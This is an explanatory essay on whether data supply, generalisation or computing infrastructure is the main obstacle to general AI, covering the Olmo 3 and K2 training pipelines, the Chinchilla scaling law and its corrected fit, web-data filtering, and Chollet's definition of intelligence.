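# Data, generalisation and computing infrastructure as barriers to general AI

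## How data, computing and generalisation enter AI training

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a hypothetical computer system that could handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people handle. Present systems such as ChatGPT already translate, write programs and pass professional exams, and researchers disagree about how far that is from general AI and what stands in the way. Three obstacles come up often, each at a different point in the process of producing an AI system. Developers may run short of suitable data, the skills a system learns may not carry over to tasks unlike those in its training, and the chips, buildings and electricity needed for training may not arrive fast enough.

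### From raw text to a tested model

A present-day general model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that turns an input (usually text) into a prediction. It consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable number called a weight or parameter. A large model has tens or hundreds of billions of these numbers. A training procedure sets them automatically by running examples through the network and slightly adjusting each one in the direction that would have made the output less wrong.

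The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, notes that outsiders know little about how the most advanced models are developed. A few teams publish everything about how they develop theirs, including the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Their models are smaller than the leading commercial ones but go through much the same stages of training.

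First comes data. Developers collect web pages, scientific papers and computer code, filter and deduplicate them, and cut the result into tokens, the units of text a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The Olmo team trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, drawn from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. The K2 team used 15.1 trillion for its largest model and about 22 trillion for four smaller ones, and roughly 10 trillion of its tokens were synthetic, meaning that a model or a program produced them instead of a person. (Token counts from different teams are only roughly comparable. The smallest K2 model has a smaller vocabulary than its siblings, so the same text comes out as more tokens.)

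The next step is pretraining, the first and broadest training stage. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the weights based on how much probability the network gave to the actual next token. This happens trillions of times and takes most of the computing used in training. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024. A shorter stage on more carefully chosen text usually follows.

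In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 team trained five separate versions of its largest model this way (for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions), merged their weights into one model, and then trained that model on worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. The data at this stage are tasks with automatic scorers, so a shortage of them is a different problem from a shortage of web text.

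The whole Olmo training sequence took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. According to Bengio and colleagues, frontier training runs cost around $500 million in computing alone.

Last, developers test the trained model. A score is a poor guide to performance on other tasks if the questions resemble the training data, or if the developers monitored the benchmark while tuning their recipe. The Olmo team therefore held back four benchmarks until release. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems the team monitored, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo base model scores 65.8 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model of the same size scores 65.6. On LBPP, a held-back programming set, Olmo scores 21.8 and Qwen 40.3. The pattern is similar in mathematics, where Olmo scores 61.9 and Qwen 64.7 on the monitored tests, and 29.6 and 40.7 on the held-back one. The scores alone can't distinguish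 between two possible explanations: tuning against a benchmark may raise scores on it without improving performance on other tests, or Qwen's training data, which is not public, may have contained something close to the held-back questions.

Even a held-back benchmark usually contains new questions of a familiar kind. Cross-domain generalisation, or transfer, is harder, since it means performing well on kinds of task that the training data did not cover.

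### Two inputs and one outcome

"General" can describe either the learning algorithm, which turns data into a model, or the trained model it produces. The Next Web's *Why the leap to general AI still can't happen yet* (2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go. Its deep-learning framework would have suited many tasks, but the program itself could not play even chess. A very general algorithm can therefore produce a very narrow model, and whether AI "generalises" depends on which of the two is meant. Claims about transfer mostly concern the trained model, although a better algorithm might be the remedy for poor transfer.

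Data, computing and generalisation are a slightly odd set of barriers to list together. Data and computing are inputs that a developer can buy, collect or run out of before training starts, whereas generalisation is a property of the outcome. When generalisation is poor, the cause may well be one of the other two. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The gap could reflect a failure to generalise or too little Ethiopian text in the training data, and it is hard to see how to tell which without adding the text and trying again.

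Developers can also turn one input into another. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the Olmo 3 models, puts the generation of their synthetic training data at about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer. The 56 days on 1,024 chips come to about 1.4 million chip-hours. The chips differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but generating the data took a good deal of computing.

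Writers have long listed obstacles to general AI, and no single list seems to be the source of the trio of data, generalisation and computing. The Next Web listed four: processing power, the thousands of examples that machines needed for each concept, trouble with novel situations, and difficulty in applying what a system learned in one setting to another. The last two are both problems of generalisation. The article concluded that general AI would require a total teardown of deep learning. A panel hosted at Stanford compiled a longer list in 2021, in AI100's *SQ12. Does it appear “building in how we think” works*. It included the end of Moore's law (the doubling of processing power every two years or so), the size and environmental cost of models, scarce data, and failure on inputs outside the training distribution. Its example of scarce data, which still holds, is that surgeons have performed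 only a few hundred heart-lung transplants, so a model that predicts their success has almost no data to learn from.

The panel's guess that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end" has held up less well, since nearly all leading models are still deep networks. The panel also called the growth of the largest models unsupportable, at a time when the computing used for training was doubling roughly every three and a half months, or growing about elevenfold a year. That growth later slowed, but only to about fivefold a year.

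### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input or property whose shortage limits progress even when everything else is plentiful. This definition is stricter and more useful than the common one, which covers anything in short supply.

A bicycle workshop with 10 frames and 100 wheels can build only 10 bicycles, even if it gets another thousand wheels. Output equals the smaller of (frames) and (wheels ÷ 2), so frames are a strict bottleneck. In a house with a gas boiler and a wood stove, the heat from the two adds up, and someone who runs out of wood can burn more gas. Wood may therefore be scarce and expensive without being a bottleneck. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is near zero for the bicycles and very large for the heating.

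In AI, data or chips can be scarce without being a bottleneck, because something else may be able to take their place. A bottleneck can also move. If the workshop had 90 more frames, the shortage of wheels would become the bottleneck.

### The scaling law

For pretraining, researchers have measured where the process lies between those poles. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

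$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a network of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how fast each penalty shrinks as $N$ or $D$ grows.

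A second rule links both quantities to computing:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$C$ is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For each token, the forward pass through the network uses about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, uses about four more, for a total of about six. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations exactly and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times this estimate.

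Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published figure, and re-estimated the formula's constants. They found that the original fit was inaccurate. The fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and rounding in the published paper added to the error.

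| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result. Now give it ten times the parameters, or ten times the tokens, or both. The corrected constants yield the following (the fourth decimal is there only so that the terms add up):

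| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.9311 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Neither input is the bottleneck in the first row, where the penalties are close to equal and a tenfold increase in either input lowers the loss by about the same amount. This balance is expected when compute is used efficiently, because the loss for a fixed compute budget is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. At that point, one per cent more parameters helps as much as one per cent more tokens. Both sides of the equation come to 0.028 for Chinchilla, whose ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became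 a rule of thumb.

In the second row, however, the data penalty is twice the size penalty, so a further tenfold increase in parameters would lower the loss by only 0.020, while a tenfold increase in tokens would lower it by 0.043. With 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large network cannot get below $E$ plus the data penalty, or 1.892. This is worse than the 1.886 in the last row, so data is a strict bottleneck to reaching that result. In the third row, the size of the network is the limiting term instead. Parameters and tokens can therefore replace each other over some range, but less effectively as their proportions become more lopsided, and past a certain point not at all.

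Developers have trained models with both far fewer and far more than 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The formula gives it a data penalty of 0.132 and a loss of 2.000, which is worse than Chinchilla's loss on much the same compute. Chinchilla also beat Gopher by more than 7 points on a broad exam-style benchmark. Gopher was limited by data because its builders followed an earlier rule that favoured size, not because the world had run out of text. More recent models tend to use many more tokens per parameter. Llama 3 70B reportedly had 15 trillion training tokens, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), which is close to the third row of the table. The 32-billion-parameter K2 model had nearly 700 tokens per parameter. The extra training can be worthwhile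 because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, and a smaller model is cheaper to run for years afterwards.

The formula's general shape, with two penalties and a floor under each, seems fairly reliable, but the exact trade-off between parameters and tokens does not. With the original constants, the same 70-billion-parameter model has a data penalty of 0.142 and a size penalty of 0.085, and using ten times the tokens gives a clearly lower predicted loss than using ten times the parameters (1.852 against 1.875). The faulty fit therefore made data look like the tighter constraint, and implied about 70 tokens per parameter where the corrected fit implies about 20. The corrected constants are not settled either. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) includes refits, on the smaller runs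 in the same dataset, that put $\beta$ at 0.44 to 0.46 depending on how the fitting procedure measures errors. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts the loss of larger runs poorly, and that its predictions get worse the further those runs are from the ones used to fit it.

The formula's omissions are a bigger limitation. $D$ counts only tokens, so a trillion tokens similar to the existing data count the same as a trillion that cover skills the dataset lacked. The formula assumes fresh text rather than text repeated several times, and it covers pretraining but not reinforcement learning. It also has no term for transfer, because $L$ measures prediction on text from the same pool as the training data. Even the loss is hard to interpret. Reducing it from 1.974 to 1.929 raises the typical probability on the correct token from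 13.9% to 14.5%, but this doesn't show what the model will newly be able to do.

### How fast the inputs are growing

According to Bengio and colleagues, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5 times a year, and training datasets about 2.5 times a year. These rates are roughly consistent with the corrected scaling law, under which a fivefold increase in compute requires about 2.2 times as many tokens. The extra growth in data is to be expected if developers favour smaller models trained for longer.

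Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, has also grown. Bengio and colleagues rely on a 2024 study that estimates its growth at 2 to 6 times a year. A better method changes the constants in the formula. In a small example from the K2 team, one model had the same training data as the team's 32-billion-parameter model and comes within a few points of it on every benchmark, but uses only about a seventh as many parameters on each token. Multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, which on these figures has grown between 10 and 30 times a year. Nearly all of the width of that range comes from the efficiency estimate.

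Projections from such rates are sensitive to the number of years they cover. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold in one place and roughly 3,000-fold in another. The first is three years of fivefold annual growth and the second is five, so they probably differ only in their starting year. Datasets grow more slowly, but the added data also needs a source. At 2.5 times a year, a corpus the size of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens would pass 130 trillion within two years.

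## The case that data is the main barrier

Public web archives hold hundreds of billions of pages. People who see data as the main barrier argue that only a small part of this text is worth training on, and that this part is hard to identify and will run out. They add that a general system would also need records of skilled work, and that most such work has never been recorded.

### From web crawl to training mix

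Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues describe how they turned it into Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of the web, the last from December 2024.

A saved web page consists largely of formatting code, menus and scripts, so a program first extracts the readable text. Simple rules then discard pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, and pages full of symbols or internal repetition. A small classifier guesses the language of each remaining page, and the team kept only English. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents. That figure overstates how much of the web is junk, because it includes good pages in other languages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), by contrast, describes a pipeline that keeps both English and Chinese.

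The next step is deduplication. Exact copies are easy to find because a hash function converts each document into a short number, and identical documents get the same number. The program then keeps one of each. Removing exact copies cut what was left by 67%, mostly because Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly.

Near-copies are harder to find, such as one news story under two sites' headers. Checking every pair among 12.8 billion documents would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. The usual shortcut, MinHash, treats each document as a set of short word sequences. The overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

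$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two pages that share 900 sequences and each have 50 of their own have an overlap $J$ of 900/1000, or 0.9. MinHash estimates this overlap without comparing the pages directly. It applies a random hash function to every sequence in a document and stores only the smallest result. The probability that two documents have the same smallest result is $J$, so documents that match under many hash functions are probably near-copies. The Olmo team then measured the true overlap within each group of suspected near-copies and kept only the most recent version, which removed another 23%.

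The last pass removes passages repeated across otherwise different documents. The team cut strings of 500 bytes or more that occurred more than once, keeping at least one copy of each, which removed 14% of the text. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu listing the months, which appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

| Stage | Web documents left | Tokens left |
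|---|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | 252.6 billion | no count |
| After rules and language check | 38.8 billion | no count |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | no count |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | about 9.5 trillion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 8.1 trillion |
| In the final mix | at most 3.2 billion | 4.5 trillion, with repeats |

The team counted documents rather than tokens until the pool was finished. The 9.5 trillion figure is an estimate that adds back the 14% of text removed in the last pass. We can't make a similar estimate for the earlier stages, because the discarded pages may have been much shorter or longer than the ones that stayed. At most about one in 80 documents from the crawl made it into the final mix.

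The surviving text still varies widely in quality, so the team scored it. They trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from examples they considered good, which included chatbot conversations and answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A high score therefore means roughly that a document resembles a helpful answer. A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. The team divided each topic into 20 quality bands, which gave them 480 bins to choose from.

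Other teams define quality differently. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses Nemotron-CC, a corpus from 99 Common Crawl snapshots, whose makers sorted documents into five tiers by benchmark performance. The JoyAI pipeline uses specially trained language models to grade every document on factual accuracy, information density, depth and several other criteria. From an education-focused web corpus, *OPEN-1B* (2026) includes only the pages that score at least 3 for educational value, roughly a quarter of the total. The order of the steps varies too. *OLMo* (2024), which describes the first model in the Olmo series, lists quality filtering before deduplication. For Dolma 3, the team scored documents after removing duplicates so that it could later deliberately repeat the best ones.

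Mixing sets how much data to take from each bin and source. The team trained many tiny models on different mixes, each with 30 million parameters and 3 billion training tokens. It then fitted a regression to predict performance on each task from the proportions in the mix, and chose the mix with the best predicted average. The chosen mix is weighted strongly towards science and software. Within a topic, the best pages may appear up to seven times and the worst not at all.

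The final mix is some of the best evidence that data is the main barrier. The team used at most about 55% of its web text but ran short of mathematics. It had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and used 152 billion, so each page appeared about four and a half times on average. It also used its code three times. Academic papers were a much better source than the web as a whole. Only about 2% of them were near-copies of another paper, and the final mix contains 805 billion tokens from a pool of 972 billion.

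Developers also try to remove test questions from training data. The Olmo team did this only for the later, shorter training stages, reasoning that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Its program samples short word sequences from each document, looks them up in the benchmarks, and extends any match in both directions to see how much of the question is there. It found entire test sets, some of them inside existing public datasets. Removing the leaked text lowered scores on several benchmarks but raised them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, apparently because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

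The final step, cutting the text into tokens, is purely mechanical.

### Where the difficulty lies

The volume of data seems manageable. The Index team compared tens of billions of documents in a single pass, and hashing and simple rules need little computing per page. Choosing among documents takes more computing, and the amount depends on how capable a model the choice requires. Scoring a document takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the work of training the same model on it. A grader with 1 billion parameters would need about 1.6 × 10²² operations to process the 8.1 trillion web tokens in the Dolma 3 pool, or 1.5% of the roughly 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations it took to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter Olmo. A grader as large as that Olmo would need about half as much computing as the pretraining itself, so there is a strong incentive to use a cruder one. The team replaced its topic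 classifier with a much simpler program to save time.

The tiny models for mixing cost next to nothing by comparison. The team's rule of thumb was five models per category, or 120 for the 24 topics, which comes to less than a ten-thousandth of the pretraining compute. (These figures leave out the ordinary processors that do the extraction and deduplication, as well as the staff.)

The main difficulty is knowing which text to keep, because text quality can only be usefully defined by its effect on a trained model. Even deduplication requires this judgement. Ettinger and colleagues note that pages with many copies tend to be slightly better than others, so removing the copies also removes a clue about quality.

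DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, ran a controlled experiment that fixed the model and the training code and varied only the data, so any difference in the results had to come from the data selection. Its own corpus, DCLM-Baseline, was built with a fairly plain recipe of rules, deduplication and a simple quality classifier. The corpus is still one of the sources in the OPEN-1B mix, and the Olmo team used it to work out their topic proportions. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on the first Dolma corpus, reports a similar comparison, in which a later release of the corpus significantly improved performance with the model held constant.

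Ettinger and colleagues ran a more recent experiment of the same type. After pretraining, they trained on 100 billion further tokens and changed only what those tokens contained. One mix left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning in favour of general text and question answering, and another did roughly the opposite. These were the benchmark scores:

| Mix | Mathematics | Code | Answering questions in words | Multiple choice outside science |
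|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and question answering | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 |

The choice of data changed the mathematics score by 33 points, although 100 billion tokens is less than 2% of the model's pretraining data. The team generated some of the mathematical data by writing 100 variations on each of 7,500 practice problems from one of the benchmarks, so part of the gain probably reflects familiarity with that type of question. The extra mathematics and code also reduced performance on general question answering.

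Results from experiments like these accumulate slowly because each one requires another training run. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares methods for one of the steps, deduplication, by training a separate 30-billion-parameter model on 294.9 billion tokens for each method. If about 3 billion of those parameters are active on each token, as the model's name suggests, one such run takes about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or half a per cent of Olmo's pretraining. A developer who tested dozens of choices this way, alone and in combination, would soon need about as much compute as the main run. Small models take less compute, but the Olmo team found that they score no better than chance on many tests, so the team had to measure how much probability the models assigned to the right answer instead.

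Processing data looks more like an ongoing expense than something that could prevent general AI. Teams outside the largest companies manage it and keep getting better at it. Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from better data. A shortage of data would be more serious, because filtering can only select from text that already exists.

### How much good text is left

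*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may lack quantity and need more of what it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. It may lack quality and need better examples of the right skills, such as expert step-by-step solutions in place of sloppy ones. Or it may lack coverage and have no examples of a skill, such as operating a particular factory machine. Forethought doesn't think any of these shortages will stop AI from improving rapidly, but it says that limited quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

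The best-known forecast about the quantity of data is *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024), on how far language models could grow before they used up the public stock of human-written text. Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. The paper's 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the worry is not a fringe one. But the paper cites the 2024 forecast for this claim, so it adds endorsements rather than new measurements. Chan and colleagues also note that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on data that models generate themselves.

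Dolma 3 gives a rough idea of how soon demand could outgrow the supply of text. Its cleaned English web text came to 8.1 trillion tokens. Repeating every page seven times, which the team allowed only for the best ones, would stretch this to 57 trillion. At the present rate of growth, a corpus the size of K2-Horizon's would pass that level in just over a year. Dolma 3 leaves out text in other languages, in books and private archives, and on pages that Common Crawl missed or the filters rejected. But if demand keeps growing at this rate, a stock ten times as large would last only two and a half years longer.

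How much running out of text would matter is less clear. Under the corrected scaling law, the data penalty at 22 trillion tokens is only 0.027, about a third of Chinchilla's, and two more years of growth at the present rate would lower it to 0.014. The formula therefore implies that the next hundred trillion tokens of ordinary web text would improve prediction only slightly, although it may not hold at this scale, and a small drop in loss may still bring useful abilities. If data is the main barrier, the reason is more likely to be its quality or coverage than its quantity.

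Data quality also has a limit, which Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling. Developers have so far improved their data by filtering out bad text and extracting what experts already know. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. But experts can't supply data that is better than the best human work, and Chan and colleagues likewise expect that humans may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems more capable than themselves. Better data would then have to come from the AI systems. Some researchers, including Genewein, Franklin and colleagues in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), expect this to go fairly smoothly. Forethought expects progress to slow at the ceiling but not to stop. It also points out that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed,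 the effect is probably small.

### Work that leaves no usable record

The coverage argument concerns *general* AI most directly. It starts with how incompletely the internet records what people do. A spreadsheet on a website shows a finished financial model but not the false starts and checks that went into building it, and much other work leaves even less of a record.

Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months to start a company that sells training data. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he believes that language models generalise poorly, and that the root cause is that existing datasets barely represent most economically important skills. Recording people at work would only partly solve this. A recording of a successful negotiation doesn't show whether a different offer would have done better or ended the talks, and a model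 needs to know about such alternatives to learn good judgement. In programming, by contrast, a developer can run any number of alternatives and see which ones pass the tests.

In the same article, Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that early language models seemed versatile because their training text was broad, and that newer models are becoming more specialised because reinforcement learning works best in fields where results can be clearly scored. He gives himself only about a 40% chance of being right.

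The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects developers to need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories" (step-by-step records of experts at work) for every skill they want a model to have. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes him alongside Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, who applies the argument to AI research. AI systems that could take over this research might find their own way around a shortage of data, but Reed argues that it consists of many separate skills, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of parallel projects and running enormous computing clusters, each of which takes experience to learn. Some of the necessary knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some depends on studies nobody has run yet.

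Reed's main example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced chips for AI. He imagines every employee wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI system's questions. He thinks developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, their first attempt would fail, and they would then have to learn how to use this new type of data. A series of such delays could lengthen a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities by several years. Forethought is more optimistic about collecting the data. It calculates that 1,000 people per job, recording their screens and surroundings for four months, would provide about 300 years of experience. Both could be right, since Reed is mostly concerned with what happens after the recordings are collected.

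Access to company data is another problem. Many companies regard their internal records as their main advantage over competitors, and AI vendors now win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects that high prices or exclusive arrangements will eventually persuade most firms in competitive industries to sell their data. It concedes that some owners might refuse at any price, and that employees may resist helping to build their own replacements.

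Training data covers new knowledge poorly, almost by definition. Today's models learned how the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, works from a huge number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a successor, no such literature would exist, and Forethought doubts that adding a handful of papers to the next training set would be enough. The system would have to write a similarly large and varied literature itself, or learn from far fewer examples.

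The coverage argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly informed opinion, some of it from people who sell datasets or RL environments. Ho's first products include datasets for bioinformatics, a field in which he says even strong recent models succeed only about 30% of the time. Peter McIntyre, who told Transformer that the supply of human experts severely limits the production of RL environments, runs a company that builds them. In the Olmo mixes, mathematical ability did fall sharply when mathematical data was missing from a late stage of training. But how many such gaps matter depends on how much a model can learn from related material, and a better learning algorithm might need far fewer examples of each skill.

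### What laboratories spend on data

Spending is one of the few indicators that don't depend on opinion. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen over two years to billions of dollars a year, while their spending on computing is in the tens of billions. On the face of it, this suggests that computing is the tighter constraint.

Economic theory gives that reading some support. A company that can buy any amount of two inputs at fixed prices will keep buying both until an extra dollar spent on either helps equally. Its spending on each is then proportional to how much a 1% increase in that input would help. If it spends ten times as much on computing as on purchased data, 1% more computing would help it ten times as much as 1% more purchased data.

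However, companies probably can't buy as much data as they like. Some of the records they need don't exist, and many owners of existing records won't sell them. A bicycle workshop that can't find another frame for sale will spend very little on frames, even if a lack of frames is all that limits its output. Low spending on data is therefore compatible with data being either the main barrier or a minor one.

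The comparison also leaves out the data that laboratories produce themselves. According to Transformer, some guesses are that this uses around 20% of their computing. If a laboratory spends $30 billion on computing and $3 billion on outside data, purchased data makes up 9% of the total. If a fifth of the computing goes into generating data, data's share rises to 27%, not counting the staff who work on it.

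Changes in the ratio would be more informative than its level, because when one input can't easily replace another, the one that becomes scarcer tends to take a growing share of spending. Ho expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years. Over five years, that would be more than $20 billion a year, in the same range as their present spending on computing. Rapid growth in data spending would not by itself show that data is the main barrier, since computing budgets are also rising quickly and companies may be buying more data because reinforcement learning has given them a new use for it.

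## The case that generalisation is the main barrier

If laboratories spend $100 billion on records of neglected skills, their models will probably get better at those skills. People who see generalisation as the main barrier doubt that the models would get much better at anything else. They think more data and computing add skills without making a model general, because a general system could handle work that nobody had prepared it for.

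### Skills bought one at a time

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel points to the many companies that now build RL environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scorers. Some teach a model to navigate a web browser, and others teach it to build financial spreadsheets in Excel. Patel argues that a human-like learner would make this work pointless, since it could pick up Excel on the job. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also describes progress as piecemeal and laborious. Spending on this training isn't conclusive evidence, though, because a laboratory that expected a much better learner in three years might still teach its present model Excel for current customers.

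A system can have many skills and still generalise poorly. Yarrow's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), a forum essay, gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that can play 57 Atari games but couldn't play a 58th. Language models have far more skills, so it takes more effort to find a task they can't do. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example that language models have been trained on the books about driving and still can't drive, though reading wouldn't teach a person to drive either. Its more serious point is that a language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't go on learning from experience as a person does.

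Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. The first practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the second practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, partly because developers take inspiration from benchmarks when choosing what to train on.

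Adam Hunt's argument goes further, implying that models are becoming less general. According to The Decoder, he thinks that programming and advanced mathematics keep improving while language quality and simple logic stagnate or get worse. Some tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, fit this pattern. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as its predecessor. Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks and worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Comparing two models can't establish a trend. Hunt also accepts that developers might combine specialised models into something more general. The K2 team did this on a small scale when it merged five separately trained versions of its model.

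Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind suspects that language models have a structural flaw. According to The Decoder, his position paper, *LLMs can't jump*, argues that they handle deduction and induction but can't invent a cause that has no precedent in language. He suggests giving them a simulated world in which they can try an action and see what would have happened otherwise.

Doubts about scaling are common among researchers. In a survey for a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. But they answered before the 2026 models existed, and they weren't asked what was missing, so some might have been worried about memory or reliability instead of transfer.

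### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, gave the argument a precise form in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He separated intelligence from skill and defined it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills or, as Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, puts it, "the ability to acquire new competencies from minimal experience". Without its weightings, Chollet's formula looks roughly like this:

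$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times GD}{P + E}$$

$GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system could not have got from its training examples. $P$ is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it has before training, and $E$ is the relevant experience it gets during training. Chollet defined all three using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task. No general method exists for calculating that length, so the formula can guide the design of tests but can't be calculated for a real model.

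Suppose two systems master the same game completely (skill = 1), and half the solution is new to them ($GD$ = 0.5). Both start with $P$ = 0.1. The quick learner needs $E$ = 0.4, which gives 0.5/0.5, or 1. The slow one needs $E$ = 9.9, which gives 0.5/10, or 0.05. By this measure, the quick learner is 20 times as intelligent as the slow one, even though they play equally well.

This is why, on Chollet's view, a high score after heavy training is weak evidence of intelligence. Practice increases $E$, and if it covers everything in the test, $GD$ falls to zero and so does the whole expression. For example, a table that contained every answer would have no intelligence by this measure, despite its perfect skill.

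A tester can't tell from a system's answers alone how it found them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, illustrates this with the puzzle of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. It could also infer that the task is impossible because each domino covers one square of each colour and the missing corners are the same colour. Both methods give the right answer, but only the colouring argument applies directly to a larger board.

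Someone could accept all of this and still deny that generalisation is a barrier. General AI, in the usual sense, has to handle the range of tasks that people handle, but it doesn't have to learn them efficiently. If a developer can train a system in every skill that matters, inefficient learning only makes the training more expensive. I think the best reply for Chollet's side is that the skills that matter change over time.

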